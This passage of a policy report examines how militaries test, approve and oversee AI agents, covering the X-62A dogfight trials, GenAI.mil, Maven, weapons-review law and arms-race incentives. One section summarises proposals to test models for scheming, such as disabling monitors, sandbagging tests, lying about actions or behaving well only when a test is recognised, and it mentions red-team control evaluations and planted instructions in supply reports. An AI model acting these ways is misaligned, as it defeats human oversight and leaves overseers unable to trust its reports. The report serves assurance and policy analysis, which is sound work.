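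That September the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reported that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. The agents also broke none of the training rules, according to TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*.

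A later set of flights tested a more gradual limit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that keeps predicting what would happen if the aircraft began an escape maneuver, such as leveling off or turning away. While the aircraft has plenty of room to escape, the pilot's commands pass through unchanged. As that room shrinks, the software mixes in more of the escape maneuver, and it can take over completely if necessary.

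In September 2024 a human pilot tried to force the X-62A past these limits in 14 tests over five flights. In one test the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and in others it had to stay on one side of an invisible boundary. It never crossed the altitude limits or the boundary, but it exceeded the g-force limit by fractions of a g because its controls respond in a more complicated way than the software's simplified model assumes. Singletary and colleagues point out that the mathematical guarantee depends on the model of the aircraft.

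The Air Force has since given the agents harder tasks. In April 2026 they used live data from an infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel program in which the school installed an outside company's agent and tested stronger rules for keeping aircraft within limits set by their users.

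These flights are good evidence that a military can safely experiment with AI it doesn't fully understand, without first proving every new version safe. They are much weaker evidence that a military can approve such AI for war, because the X-62A is a research aircraft with a pilot ready to take over, and because an agent can stay within every safety limit and still lose the fight. In 2024 Colonel James Valpiani, the commandant of the Test Pilot School, said in a video quoted by TWZ that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine-learning agents for flight-critical systems.

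### Why planning is harder to bound than flight

Altitude can be measured, and an aircraft at 18,000 feet is below an 18,700-foot floor whatever the enemy is doing. Engineers' equations predict fairly well where the aircraft will be in ten seconds. When it gets too close to a limit, it can usually do something safe, such as level off.

A headquarters has no instrument that measures how exposed an attack is, partly because the enemy hides its plans. There may also be no safe fallback, because the unit stays where it is when the checker blocks a proposal, and that could be the worst place for it.

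Intelligence work has similar problems. Suppose an agent assesses whether an enemy is massing tanks near a border. The army can restrict which sources the agent reads and require at least two for every conclusion. A checker can count the sources, but it would have much more trouble noticing that they all repeat the same rumor.

The enemy also makes a declared envelope less reliable. Richard and colleagues note that the conditions for self-driving cars are relatively easy to state in advance, while those for command are contested. An enemy can look for gaps in the declaration, and one who learned that an agent relied on a single road database would have good reason to corrupt it. An army can therefore put firm limits on what a planning agent reads and does, but it has to rely on sampling and human review to check the quality of the agent's advice.

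### American proposals and British practice

Some reformers want to build tests for general-purpose models into the Pentagon's existing procedures. Pistillo and Stix drew on work at the evaluator Apollo Research for *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, which they wrote in October 2025 for officials who were due to revise the government's guidance on AI assurance.

Pistillo and Stix recommend testing for "scheming", in which a model pursues goals its users don't share and hides this from them. Testers would look for models that disable their monitors, deliberately do badly in tests or lie about what they have done. They concede that no test can show that a model is reliable, since these tests only find signs that it isn't. They therefore add control evaluations, in which a red team acts as a hostile model would and tries to defeat the safeguards around it. This fits the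 reformers' approach, because the safeguards are supposed to work even if the model behaved well only because it recognized a test. However, the red team has to be at least as skilled at defeating safeguards as the model, which will become harder as models improve.

Testers would run both sets of tests first in developmental testing and then in operational testing, which would begin with unclassified information and low-stakes work such as automating documents. If the model did something suspicious in operational testing, they would send it back to developmental testing, where they could rerun the same situation thousands of times. Agencies would set acceptable failure rates in the test plan before seeing any results. No one can yet justify an exact threshold for scheming, so Pistillo and Stix would use these rates mainly to exclude clearly unacceptable models.

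They also suggest putting the requirements into contracts while the guidance is still pending. In 2025 the Pentagon hired OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to develop prototypes under "other transaction" agreements, whose terms the two sides can negotiate freely. A company could lose the follow-on production contract if its model failed the tests. That would give the company a strong reason to cooperate, but only if the Pentagon was willing to go without the model.

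Britain has already adopted several of the reformers' ideas in a general policy. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, is a directive on AI use throughout the armed forces and the ministry. It covers digital systems as well as robots, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Implementing dependable AI in Defence*, so it applies whether or not an agent counts as a weapon. Officials consider the risks from AI as part of the safety case for the whole system. A separate safety policy, the ministry's *JSP815 Element 7* (2026), puts a proposed operating envelope in the safety case for equipment from the concept and design stages.

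Related guidance for British suppliers calls for "system cards", which describe a whole AI system and its surroundings as well as the model inside it. It also treats assurance as a cycle of repeated review, as Burges Salmon explains. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports that each organization in the ministry nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer in response to JSP 936. There is therefore someone to consult when an approval needs renewing.

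Applying the directive is harder than writing it. A June 2026 review by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, summarized by Pulse Augur, identified eight areas of practical difficulty. Britain's example shows that a defense ministry is willing to adopt such rules, but it is much weaker evidence of whether its officials would refuse an agent that commanders wanted.

### Whether a bounded agent is still useful

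Critics can object that the restrictions that get the agent approved also remove the versatility that made the army want it, leaving only a planner for supply trucks. Suppose an engineer's message mentions cracks in a bridge on the main fuel route. A human officer who saw it would reroute the trucks, but the agent can't read messages, so it keeps sending trucks over the bridge until somebody updates the road database.

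Reformers can answer that a general-purpose model is still useful inside a narrow role because it can handle badly written status reports and combinations of shortages that no programmer anticipated. The army can also use the same model for fuel, maintenance schedules and translation, with different limits for each, which may be much cheaper than building three separate programs. To measure how much the limits reduce performance, the army could let a less restricted version read the engineers' messages, withhold its proposals from the staff, and compare the two versions after a month. If the less restricted version did much better, the army would know which limit to loosen first and what new tests to run.

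Approving bounded agents works well for work that divides into separate jobs. A lot of headquarters work doesn't, since a decision about fuel affects the timing of an attack, which affects where the air defenses should go. An army could approve twelve bounded agents for twelve jobs, but if they exchanged proposals, there would be 66 pairs of agents to test, before counting larger groups. If they didn't, human officers would still have to combine the results, which may be the slowest and hardest part of planning. Bounded approval would therefore let many agents into a headquarters while holding back the general-purpose agent that commanders might want most.

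### Supervision at machine speed

The approval also depends on officers reading each proposal carefully. Official policies give little guidance on how to ensure this. The Cove, an Australian Army website, contrasts the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" with the British "appropriate human oversight", and neither phrase specifies how many proposals one officer can judge in an hour. Richard and colleagues did not assess methods for testing supervision, because that would require experiments on human operators. They warn that without clear criteria, a promise of human oversight rests on an operator's presence rather than on evidence that the operator is in control.

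One answer is to use automatic limits for urgent cases. The X-62A's safety trips, for example, disconnect the AI without waiting for the pilot. This suits dangers a computer can measure. For other dangers, Sahoo proposes measuring human control continuously. Software would track six things, including whether the agent's beliefs match the operator's and whether it changes its behavior as much as the operator orders. The lowest of the six scores would determine how much the agent may do, and software outside the agent would take away its tools as that score fell.

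Sahoo illustrates this with an invented mission by eight surveillance drones. After 23 minutes, the enemy feeds them false data about a target. Five minutes later, the commander tells them to ignore it, but one drone moves only 40 percent of its sensor time elsewhere. The control score drops to 0.58 out of 1, and the system restricts all eight drones to reversible actions until the commander has reset the drone's beliefs. The scenario makes the mechanism clear, but its numbers are assumptions. A real system would also have to work out what the commander meant and what the drone believed before it could score either.

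A simpler answer is to slow the agent down, as the limit of 20 proposals per shift is meant to do. Commanders under attack will want to lift that limit, and testers can at least tell them how many more mistakes officers would miss. Suppose officers catch 90 percent of serious mistakes when they see 20 proposals in a shift, but only 60 percent when they see 100. If 1 proposal in 100 contains a serious mistake, they miss an average of 0.02 per shift at the slower pace and 0.4 at the faster one. The commander would get five times as many proposals, but officers would miss twenty times as many serious mistakes.

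## The view that the rules mostly miss general-purpose AI

Testing, legal review and bounded approval begin when an organization presents a system as needing approval. People who think the rules will mostly miss general-purpose AI expect this to happen rarely. They think agents will arrive as office software, coding tools and planning aids, and that headquarters will depend on them before anyone treats them as military systems. Even if an agent is limited to 20 proposals a shift, a commander who wants more may not need to lift the limit, because someone on the staff can build another agent.

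### How office software reaches a headquarters

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI models to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model available. ChatGPT and Grok followed in August 2026, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Nichols (2026) reports in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that the platform reached 1.5 million users in six months.

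Users can also build their own agents. In April 2026 Jacob Glassman, a Pentagon research official, said they had built 100,000 in about two weeks, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*. That is about 7,000 a day, far more than any test office could examine. Most of them probably do routine paperwork. As an example of the platform's value, Glassman cited a report to Congress that a short-handed team had used it to produce. He did not expect "cold, hard metrics" for all the efficiency gains, and compared the problem to measuring what offices gained when computers replaced typewriters. That attitude is reasonable for office software but much less so for software that helps plan an attack.

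The headquarters agent could start as a small office tool. Suppose a supply officer builds an agent to summarize the morning's status reports. It saves her an hour a day, so a month later she gives it access to the readiness database, then starts asking it which units the corps could move. The operations staff hears about this and begins to use the answers. If the Army had bought an agent for this job as a major program, it would probably have stalled at the test plan. But the Army has not started a program, and each step looked like a small improvement to office software.

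One obstacle is that GenAI.mil handles unclassified information, while much operational data is classified. That obstacle is shrinking, as the Pentagon announced agreements in May 2026 with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use" (U.S. Department of War, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, 2026).

Some units already build agents and other software close to operations. During the war with Iran, technical experts prototyped dozens of apps alongside the staff of Transportation Command, which moves American forces around the world (Vincent, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, 2026). An Army Cyber Command task force has mapped out a whole network-defense team of agents (Lawrence, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, 2026). In Defense One's *Agentic-AI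 tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a Pentagon intelligence security official described the enthusiasm for such projects and said that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

### What a security authorization shows

Software faces one serious check before it is connected to a military network, when officials decide whether it is secure enough for the data it will handle. According to Vincent, the models on GenAI.mil have cleared Impact Level 5, the highest authorization for systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. A program manager can truthfully call such a model "authorized", but the authorization is weak evidence that the model gives good advice.

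| | Security authorization | Operational test |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Is the software safe to connect to this network and its data? | Can typical users do their job with it under realistic conditions? |
| Typical evidence | Access controls, encryption, activity logs, attempts to break in | Exercises with ordinary staff, judged against the mission |
| A fault it should reveal | The agent sends unit locations to an outside server | The agent proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack |

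An agent could pass either check and fail the other. The two overlap a little, since a security team might discover that an enemy can plant instructions in a supply report. But a security team would have no reason to object to an agent that keeps every secret and misjudges the battle.

Defenders of this arrangement can point out that armies have planned operations with spreadsheets for decades without operationally testing the software. But a spreadsheet performs a calculation that its user wrote and can inspect. An agent chooses its own sources and steps, so an officer who relies on it delegates some judgment as well as arithmetic.

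Of the models the Pentagon initially promised for GenAI.mil, only Claude was not added. A contract dispute, rather than a test result, kept it off the platform. Anthropic wanted to bar the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded access for any lawful purpose.

### Maven and Agent Network

Palantir's Maven Smart System, the best-documented military decision-support system, combines intelligence and other data to speed up targeting. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first experimented with it in August 2020, without much success. By 2022, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), 20 people using Maven could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

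Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran. *The Pentagon’s AI-First Doctrine* (2026), from the Israeli research institute INSS, cites reports that the military also used Claude, a general-purpose model, in that war for intelligence analysis, target identification and simulations.

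In March 2026 the Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered the department to make Maven a program of record, a formal program with its own stable funding. Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every combatant command was already using it. Formal status could bring more scrutiny, because DOT&E would have a defined program to place under its oversight. But the order came more than five years after the first experiment, and after the military had used the system in war. Even if the rules eventually apply to successful software, they may apply too late to affect the decision to use it.

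Agent Network uses agents to search for developments that commanders should act on. The agents are meant to present options "within seconds", according to the U.S. Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The Pentagon's AI office leads the project with the commands responsible for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe, and the contractors include Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra. The department says in the announcement that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously. However, on its AI website, it describes the project's scope as running "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", the kill chain being the steps from finding a target to striking it.

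The department has promised rigorous testing throughout Agent Network's development and fielding. If it keeps that promise, Agent Network will be evidence against the view that the rules miss such systems. But the announcement does not specify the testers, the standard the agents must meet or the consequences of failing, and no test results appear to be public. It is also getting harder to find out who is responsible. In November 2026 the AI office, newly renamed the Super Intelligence Office, listed only its two top officials on its website, and spokespeople would not confirm who runs Maven, according to Vincent's *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026).

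### What the software acquisition pathway requires

If the Army does start a formal program for its headquarters agent, it would probably use the software acquisition pathway, the Pentagon's set of rules for buying software that changes often. In the planning phase, program staff write strategies for acquisition, testing, cybersecurity and support. In the execution phase, they give users an early working version and then improve it in short cycles, each of which includes testing.

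In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined how well these rules fit AI. They followed two hypothetical programs, one for AI and one for ordinary software, through the planning phase. At each required document or decision, they checked whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no guidance on the properties that distinguish AI, such as its dependence on training data.

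Lugo and Davis found that the rules provided a workable foundation, consistently supporting modular software and general cybersecurity requirements. But the rules gave weak or no direction on managing training data, tracing which model produced a result, deciding when to retrain, and dealing with performance that declines over time. Other Pentagon documents fill some of these gaps, but some of the documents are only advisory, and program offices have to work out how everything fits together. Lugo and Davis recommend adding an AI track to the existing pathway.

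A conscientious manager could still write a demanding test strategy for the headquarters agent, but a manager in a hurry could write one that covered response times, access controls and whether proposals displayed correctly, with little about whether the proposals were any good. The operational testing manual might have supplied the missing standard, but it excludes generative AI. Lugo and Davis studied documents, mostly as they stood in November 2025, so they could identify where guidance was missing but not how often real programs test badly.

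In September 2026 a new Pentagon instruction filled part of the gap, as Harper reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026). It requires the military services and other parts of the department to check that AI-enabled capabilities meet performance benchmarks before deployment, and to keep monitoring them afterwards. Software teams must record which models and versions they used to write or test code, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security. These rules may work fairly well for coding tools, since testers can examine the finished program whether a person or an AI wrote it. They are less reassuring for agents that give advice, because the organization that wants the agent also decides whether its benchmarks are good enough.

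All these duties are easier to apply when someone has defined what the software is for. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including four purchases at the Pentagon. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that companies sometimes offered agencies AI that they had no specific requirement for. Testers then have no specification to verify the product against. Agencies also buy AI as a continuing service, which the supplier may keep changing. GAO found that the Pentagon did not systematically collect lessons from its purchases, such as which contract terms on testing had worked, and the department agreed to start doing so.

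Congress has also ordered assessments that apply whether or not a system is classified as a weapon. Section 1533 of the 2026 defense act sets up a team to evaluate military AI systems, according to *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, published by ARI, an advocacy group that supported the provision. The team could evaluate software that the traditional tests don't cover, but an assessment restrains an agent only if someone can withhold the agent from use after a bad result.

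### Is a system that recommends targets a weapon?

Weapons law might cover what the buying rules miss, but only if software that recommends targets counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare under Article 36.

Such software is hard to call a weapon, because it injures nobody by itself, but there is a better case for calling it a means of warfare. If McClelland's mine-clearing vehicle is a means because it directly adds to a force's ability to attack, software that finds the targets would seem to qualify too. Some decision-support systems can do more than recommend. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of software that writes a target assignment in the correct format and sends it to the relevant unit. This is close to what a fire-control computer does, and few people would treat that computer as separate from the gun it aims.

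An AI system may need review even if an officer approves its recommendations. States review rifles even though a soldier decides whether to fire them. A review is meant to find out in advance whether people can use the equipment lawfully, and an officer who can't tell a good recommendation from a bad one may be unable to use the system lawfully.

Opponents of this reading can answer that almost everything in a headquarters helps a force find and hit targets, including satellite photographs, radios and weather forecasts. If every aid to a decision counted as a means of warfare, lawyers would have to review the whole headquarters, and they would probably do it badly. The law also already regulates the decision itself, since a commander must take feasible steps to verify a target whether a scout or an agent suggested it. A legal review of the software could even make officers less careful about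 verification if they began to assume that the lawyers had cleared its recommendations.

A state could limit the duty by reading the word "directly" strictly. An agent that schedules fuel deliveries contributes to an attack only remotely. One that ranks particular buildings for attack contributes directly, and one that sends the chosen building's coordinates to a missile crew does so even more clearly. This distinction seems sensible, but a general-purpose agent could move from the first task to the others within hours, without any change to its software. The state would have to review each use, as in Copeland's functional review, and someone would have to notice when the use changed.

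The argument that recommendation software creates a new *method* of warfare rests on changes to the procedure around the software. Suppose that instead of having analysts develop each target, an army has officers approve lists that an agent produces every hour. The missiles are the same, but the army has arguably adopted a new way of using them. But headquarters change their procedures constantly, and the duty to review new methods would be unworkable if every change counted as one. Reviewers would need to decide which changes alter how the force chooses whom to attack.

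On balance, the argument for review is strong when software nominates specific targets and weak when it does general planning. The argument has less force in the United States, whose review policy leaves out means and methods of warfare. Even a broad reading of the rules would leave out much of the danger from the headquarters agent, because weapons law mainly protects civilians and enemy soldiers, while a bad reassignment of units endangers the army's own troops.

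### Directive 3000.09 and the chain from detection to strike

Similarly, Directive 3000.09 does not cover an agent that only makes recommendations. If the agent is part of a system that can fire, the directive classifies that system according to whether an operator has selected the targets.

The directive allows an operator to select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security points out that the directive does not specify how tightly bounded a group must be. If a formation scatters before the drones arrive, it is unclear whether they may hunt its tanks one by one. A target list written by an agent raises a similar question, because an officer who approves 40 targets with one click has in some sense selected them, though the agent has done most of the choosing.

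Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, want to extend the directive to this software. In *Defining Autonomy*, they argue that the definition of an autonomous weapon already describes a function, selecting and engaging targets, but that people still apply it to drones and missiles. In modern war, software increasingly combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs drones. They would therefore treat the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system. Their definition covers any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is in a munition or in the software that commands one.

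This would close a gap left by testing components separately. Suppose a command program chooses targets and sends each of 50 drones to an exact location. An evaluator who tested each drone alone would see it fly where it was told and could conclude that none of the drones selects a target, although the system as a whole does.

It is less clear that the proposal covers software that needs an officer's approval. Bondar and Mande write that any agent whose actions can lead to a kill would fall within the directive's scope. But their formal definition requires the ability to act without further intervention, and an agent that must wait for approval lacks that ability. Officials could answer that the approval step is only a setting, so an agent that could fire with the step removed already has the ability. The Altius drone operates as a semi-autonomous weapon because a person makes the final decision,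 which suggests that the Pentagon may not accept that argument.

The broader wording could cover too many agents. Even the supply agent might need senior approval, because a decision about fuel can lead to a kill. Three senior officials could not seriously review thousands of agents and would probably approve most of them without examining them. Bondar and Mande want mature evaluation of the software, but they don't intend their proposal as a brake. They also want the United States to experiment with autonomy immediately and field this kind of software faster.

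The House Armed Services Committee took another approach in its June 2026 draft of the annual defense bill. The draft would have the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This covers planning and target development, whether or not the software counts as a weapon. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, another think tank, called it a "big change". How much the draft would restrain agents depends on the guidelines, which could require independent tests or merely tell commanders to use good judgment.

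### Whether human approval fills the gap

Defenders of the current rules can reply that the rules still cover everything important. The missile went through its own tests and legal review, and a person decides whether to fire it. The agent only offers a suggestion, as a junior officer might.

The missile's tests, however, measure only how it performs after someone enters the coordinates. If the coordinates are wrong, a missile that lands within a few meters of its aim point will still destroy the wrong building. The reply therefore depends on how well people check the recommendations.

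The pace of the Iran campaign raises doubts about how carefully people checked targets, but it doesn't settle the question. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Careful checking was still possible with enough staff, because many people can check targets at once and planners may have prepared some of the list long before the war. If each target needed half an hour of an officer's time, 42 officers on 12-hour shifts could have checked all 1,000. A team of 20 would have had at most about 14 minutes for each. The average over the 38 days was about 340 targets a day, which would have needed only 14 or 15 officers. The public doesn't know whether commanders assigned enough people, and *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense institute RUSI,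 calls the degree of human oversight in the campaign unclear.

Automation may also remove people who used to catch mistakes. Clark told Air & Space Forces Magazine that conventional planning brings together many people with different expertise, which builds in checks and balances. Some of the 2,000 people in the 2003 comparison may have known the area, or asked why a building was on the list. Others presumably just moved data between systems, and the army loses little by replacing them.

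A strike on an Iranian school during the war shows how a human check can fail. The building had once belonged to a military base, and American intelligence maps did not show its conversion to civilian use. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, a preliminary Central Command assessment found that the school was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told The New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology.

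Both accounts may be right, since outdated maps have misled people even when no AI was involved. But the case weakens the claim that human approval is a sufficient safeguard. Even a careful officer will approve a recommendation if she checks it against the same old map, which shows a military building. If the software and the officer each missed one error in ten independently, only one in a hundred would get past both, but the second check would add almost nothing if they relied on the same faulty record.

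Other evidence is mostly expert opinion. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This is consistent with older research on how people supervise automation. But neither the testimony nor one disastrous strike shows how often American officers catch a bad recommendation.

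The Pentagon could measure this by giving ordinary targeting staffs realistic lists with known errors, including some from outdated records, and counting how many errors they catch at different speeds. That would be an operational test of the software and its users together. A department that wants to rely on human approval instead of testing the agent would need this kind of test to show that the approval works.

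## The view that competing militaries will loosen the rules

Testing whether a targeting staff catches planted errors would take officers away from a war, or from preparing for one. A government that thinks a rival is about to overtake it may decide that it can't spare them. On this view, the rules for testing and review will weaken even where they cover agents and competent people enforce them. This can happen even if every government thinks testing is useful, because each might prefer that both sides test, but neither wants to test alone.

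### A race between two armies

Suppose two rival countries, A and B, are each developing an agent that picks targets for missiles. Each can test its agent for a year or cut the tests and field it now. The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

A country that fields its agent while the other is still testing gains 6 points of advantage, and the other country loses 6. If both field at the same time, neither gains an advantage. An untested agent also causes accidents. These do 4 points of harm to its owner, perhaps by firing on friendly troops, and 4 to the rival, perhaps by hitting a city or starting a battle that neither government wanted. For simplicity, tested agents cause no accidents. In each pair of results, A's comes first.

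| | B tests | B cuts tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 0, 0 | −10, 2 |
| **A cuts tests** | 2, −10 | −8, −8 |

If B tests, A gets 0 by testing and 2 by cutting tests (6 for going first, minus 4 for accidents). If B cuts tests, A gets −10 by testing and −8 by cutting tests. Whatever B does, A does better by cutting tests, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both cut tests and get −8, although both would get 0 if they tested.

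Countries that expect to race repeatedly might escape the dilemma if each can find out when the other has cheated. A could promise to test each new agent for as long as B did the same. If B cheated and A found out, A would stop testing too, so B would gain 2 once and then get −8 in every later round. Cheating would be hard to detect, though, because armies keep test results secret to avoid revealing their weapons' weaknesses, and an agent in service looks much the same from outside whether its owner tested it for a year or a week.

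### When cutting tests is a mistake

The best choice changes if an unreliable weapon mainly harms its owner. Suppose accidents still do 8 points of harm, but 7 points fall on the owner and 1 on the rival.

| | B tests | B cuts tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 0, 0 | −7, −1 |
| **A cuts tests** | −1, −7 | −8, −8 |

A now does better if it tests its agents, whatever B does. If B rushes an untested agent into service, A loses 7 points by continuing to test, but it would lose 8 by copying B.

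In both tables, a country should cut tests only if the advantage of going first is greater than the harm it would itself suffer from accidents. Harm to the rival makes the outcome worse but doesn't affect the choice, and the same would be true of harm to civilians in other countries.

Testing can also be the best choice when accidents harm both sides equally. If untested agents worked so badly that going first was worth only 3 points, a country would no longer gain by cutting tests. A country with a long lead wouldn't gain either. If A is two years ahead and its tests take one year, it can finish them and still be first.

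Sometimes the best choice depends on what the rival is doing. Suppose a country gains 3 points by going first and loses 8 by falling behind, because falling behind could mean losing a war. An untested agent's accidents do 5 points of harm to its owner and 3 to the rival. Country A should then test if country B tests, and cut tests if B does. If each country could see that the other was testing, neither would have a reason to stop. But A can't see B's standards, and it does better by cutting tests if it thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that B has cut them, so a false intelligence report could start the race. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, some American military leaders have made a similarly conditional argument that the United States may have to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

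The headquarters agent, which proposes moving units between tasks, resembles the weapon that mainly harms its owner, because its mistakes get its own side's troops killed. Rivalry should therefore create less pressure to loosen its tests than to loosen those of an agent whose mistakes kill foreign civilians. But this assumes that a government weighs harm to its troops as a person weighs harm to herself. An official who gets credit for fielding an agent quickly may have moved to another job by the time the agent's mistakes lead to a lost battle.

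### The January 2026 strategy memo

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the race argument official policy on January 9, 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a memo to the department's senior leaders, he wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, that "speed wins", and that the department had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It was one of three coordinated memos issued that day, which the law firm Holland & Knight summarized in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

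Hegseth did not define "alignment". AI researchers use the word for how well a system does what people want, and if he meant that, he was calling for the department to field some agents that it knows may misbehave. Officials also use it for agreement among offices, and if he meant that, the sentence is an ordinary complaint about bureaucracy. Either way, he judged that the benefit of going first outweighs the harm from mistakes. The memo does not estimate either one or describe any rival's test standards. It also states that the United States is already ahead, which suggests that the country has time for some testing.

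Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to arrange with suppliers to get the latest models to the troops within 30 days of public release. This is to be a primary criterion for buying models.

The 30 days begin when an American AI company such as Google releases a model, even if no rival military has fielded anything new. The memo attributes the race partly to the pace of commercial innovation. The policy is therefore imperfect evidence that rivalry loosens rules, since officials who disliked slow procedures and admired technology companies might have written much the same memo without a rival.

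The memo lists testing among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with contracting, hiring, data sharing and security authorizations. The wording leaves unclear whether Hegseth wanted less evidence or only wanted it sooner. Officials are to weigh risks as if the country were at war.

To remove these obstacles, Hegseth directed the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly. The board can waive requirements not set by statute and refer other obstacles to more senior officials. So it can't waive the operational test that section 4171 requires before full-rate production, but on the memo's wording it could waive the Pentagon's manual on testing AI, and perhaps the testing rules in Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons.

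Even the American legal review of weapons rests on policy. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) traces the requirement to another Pentagon directive, 5000.01. It is unclear whether the board would claim the power to waive that review. Without it, the laws of war would still bind American forces, but commanders would have less help in following them. Hegseth did not require the board to publish its waivers, so the public may never learn how often it grants them.

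The memo may affect testing more through incentives than through waivers. The AI office must rank a wide set of AI projects by speed and impact, and senior officials receive monthly reports. Future funding is to depend mainly on measures of how much people use each system and how it affects the mission. A manager who spends two extra months on tests falls in the speed ranking immediately, but if those tests prevent a disaster, the rankings are unlikely to show it. A good measure of mission impact would reward reliability, but counting users is much easier than finding out whether an agent's advice was right.

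Hegseth does offer continuous experiments as a partial substitute for traditional tests, with troops using AI systems and reporting problems within days. These experiments resemble the reformers' staged fielding and should reveal common faults quickly. They are much less likely to reveal a fault that occurs once in 10,000 proposals, or one that users don't recognize as a fault.

### The president's memorandum

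On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a broader set of orders, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It covers the intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces and replaces a Biden administration memorandum. Some of its orders speed up AI adoption, while others require evidence that the AI works.

| Order | Deadline | Possible effect on testing |
|---|---|---|
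| Update Directive 3000.09, then review it every year | September 3, 2026 | Could weaken or strengthen the rules for autonomous weapons |
| Change buying procedures so that agencies get the most advanced models quickly, from several companies | October 3, 2026 | Less time to test each model, and more models to test |
| Submit standard TEVV methods for national security AI | October 3, 2026 | Could give testers an agreed method for judging agents |
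| Submit a joint strategy for managing AI risks | October 3, 2026 | Would set minimum security practices |

The memorandum requires agencies to assure that all the AI they adopt is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Its definition of robustness includes maintaining performance outside the conditions for which a system was intended. Read strictly, this standard is harder to meet than the bounded approvals reformers want, and few open-ended agents could meet it. But the memorandum sets no minimum level of robustness and names no official who must block a system that falls short, so the standard could have little effect.

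Another provision could help testers by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. It is aimed at suppliers who might interfere with military operations, but it would also stop a supplier from quietly replacing a model that an army had tested. The government could still choose to replace the model every month, as Hegseth's 30-day target encourages.

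### Whether the new rules have appeared

As of early December 2026, three months after the deadline for revising Directive 3000.09, the January 2023 version still appears to be the latest one public. Wood and Hamilton treated its reviews as current on September 23, almost three weeks after the update was due. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished a revision without releasing it, although it cleared the 2023 version for public release. Until it publishes a new text, outsiders can't tell whether the rules have become looser or stricter.

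It is also unclear whether the standard TEVV methods are finished. The president ordered agencies to submit them for review before publication "where appropriate" and allowed them to be classified, so they could exist in secret. A classified method might be good enough for testers with clearances, but outside researchers couldn't check it for mistakes.

The missing directive is some evidence against a simple version of the race argument, in which leaders who want speed quickly get weaker rules. Six months after the president's order, the published safeguards for autonomous weapons have not changed. But an army can loosen its practice without changing its best-known rule. Under the January memo, the military has been moving new models toward the troops for almost eleven months, with no public standard method for testing agents.

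The annual reviews could matter more than the first update. CSIS emphasizes that they are meant to keep the directive up to date with AI. More than ten years passed between the original directive and the 2023 version, a long time for rules about software. With yearly reviews, officials could correct mistakes and cover new kinds of agent, but people who find the rules too strict would also have a regular chance to weaken them.

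### The case for moving faster

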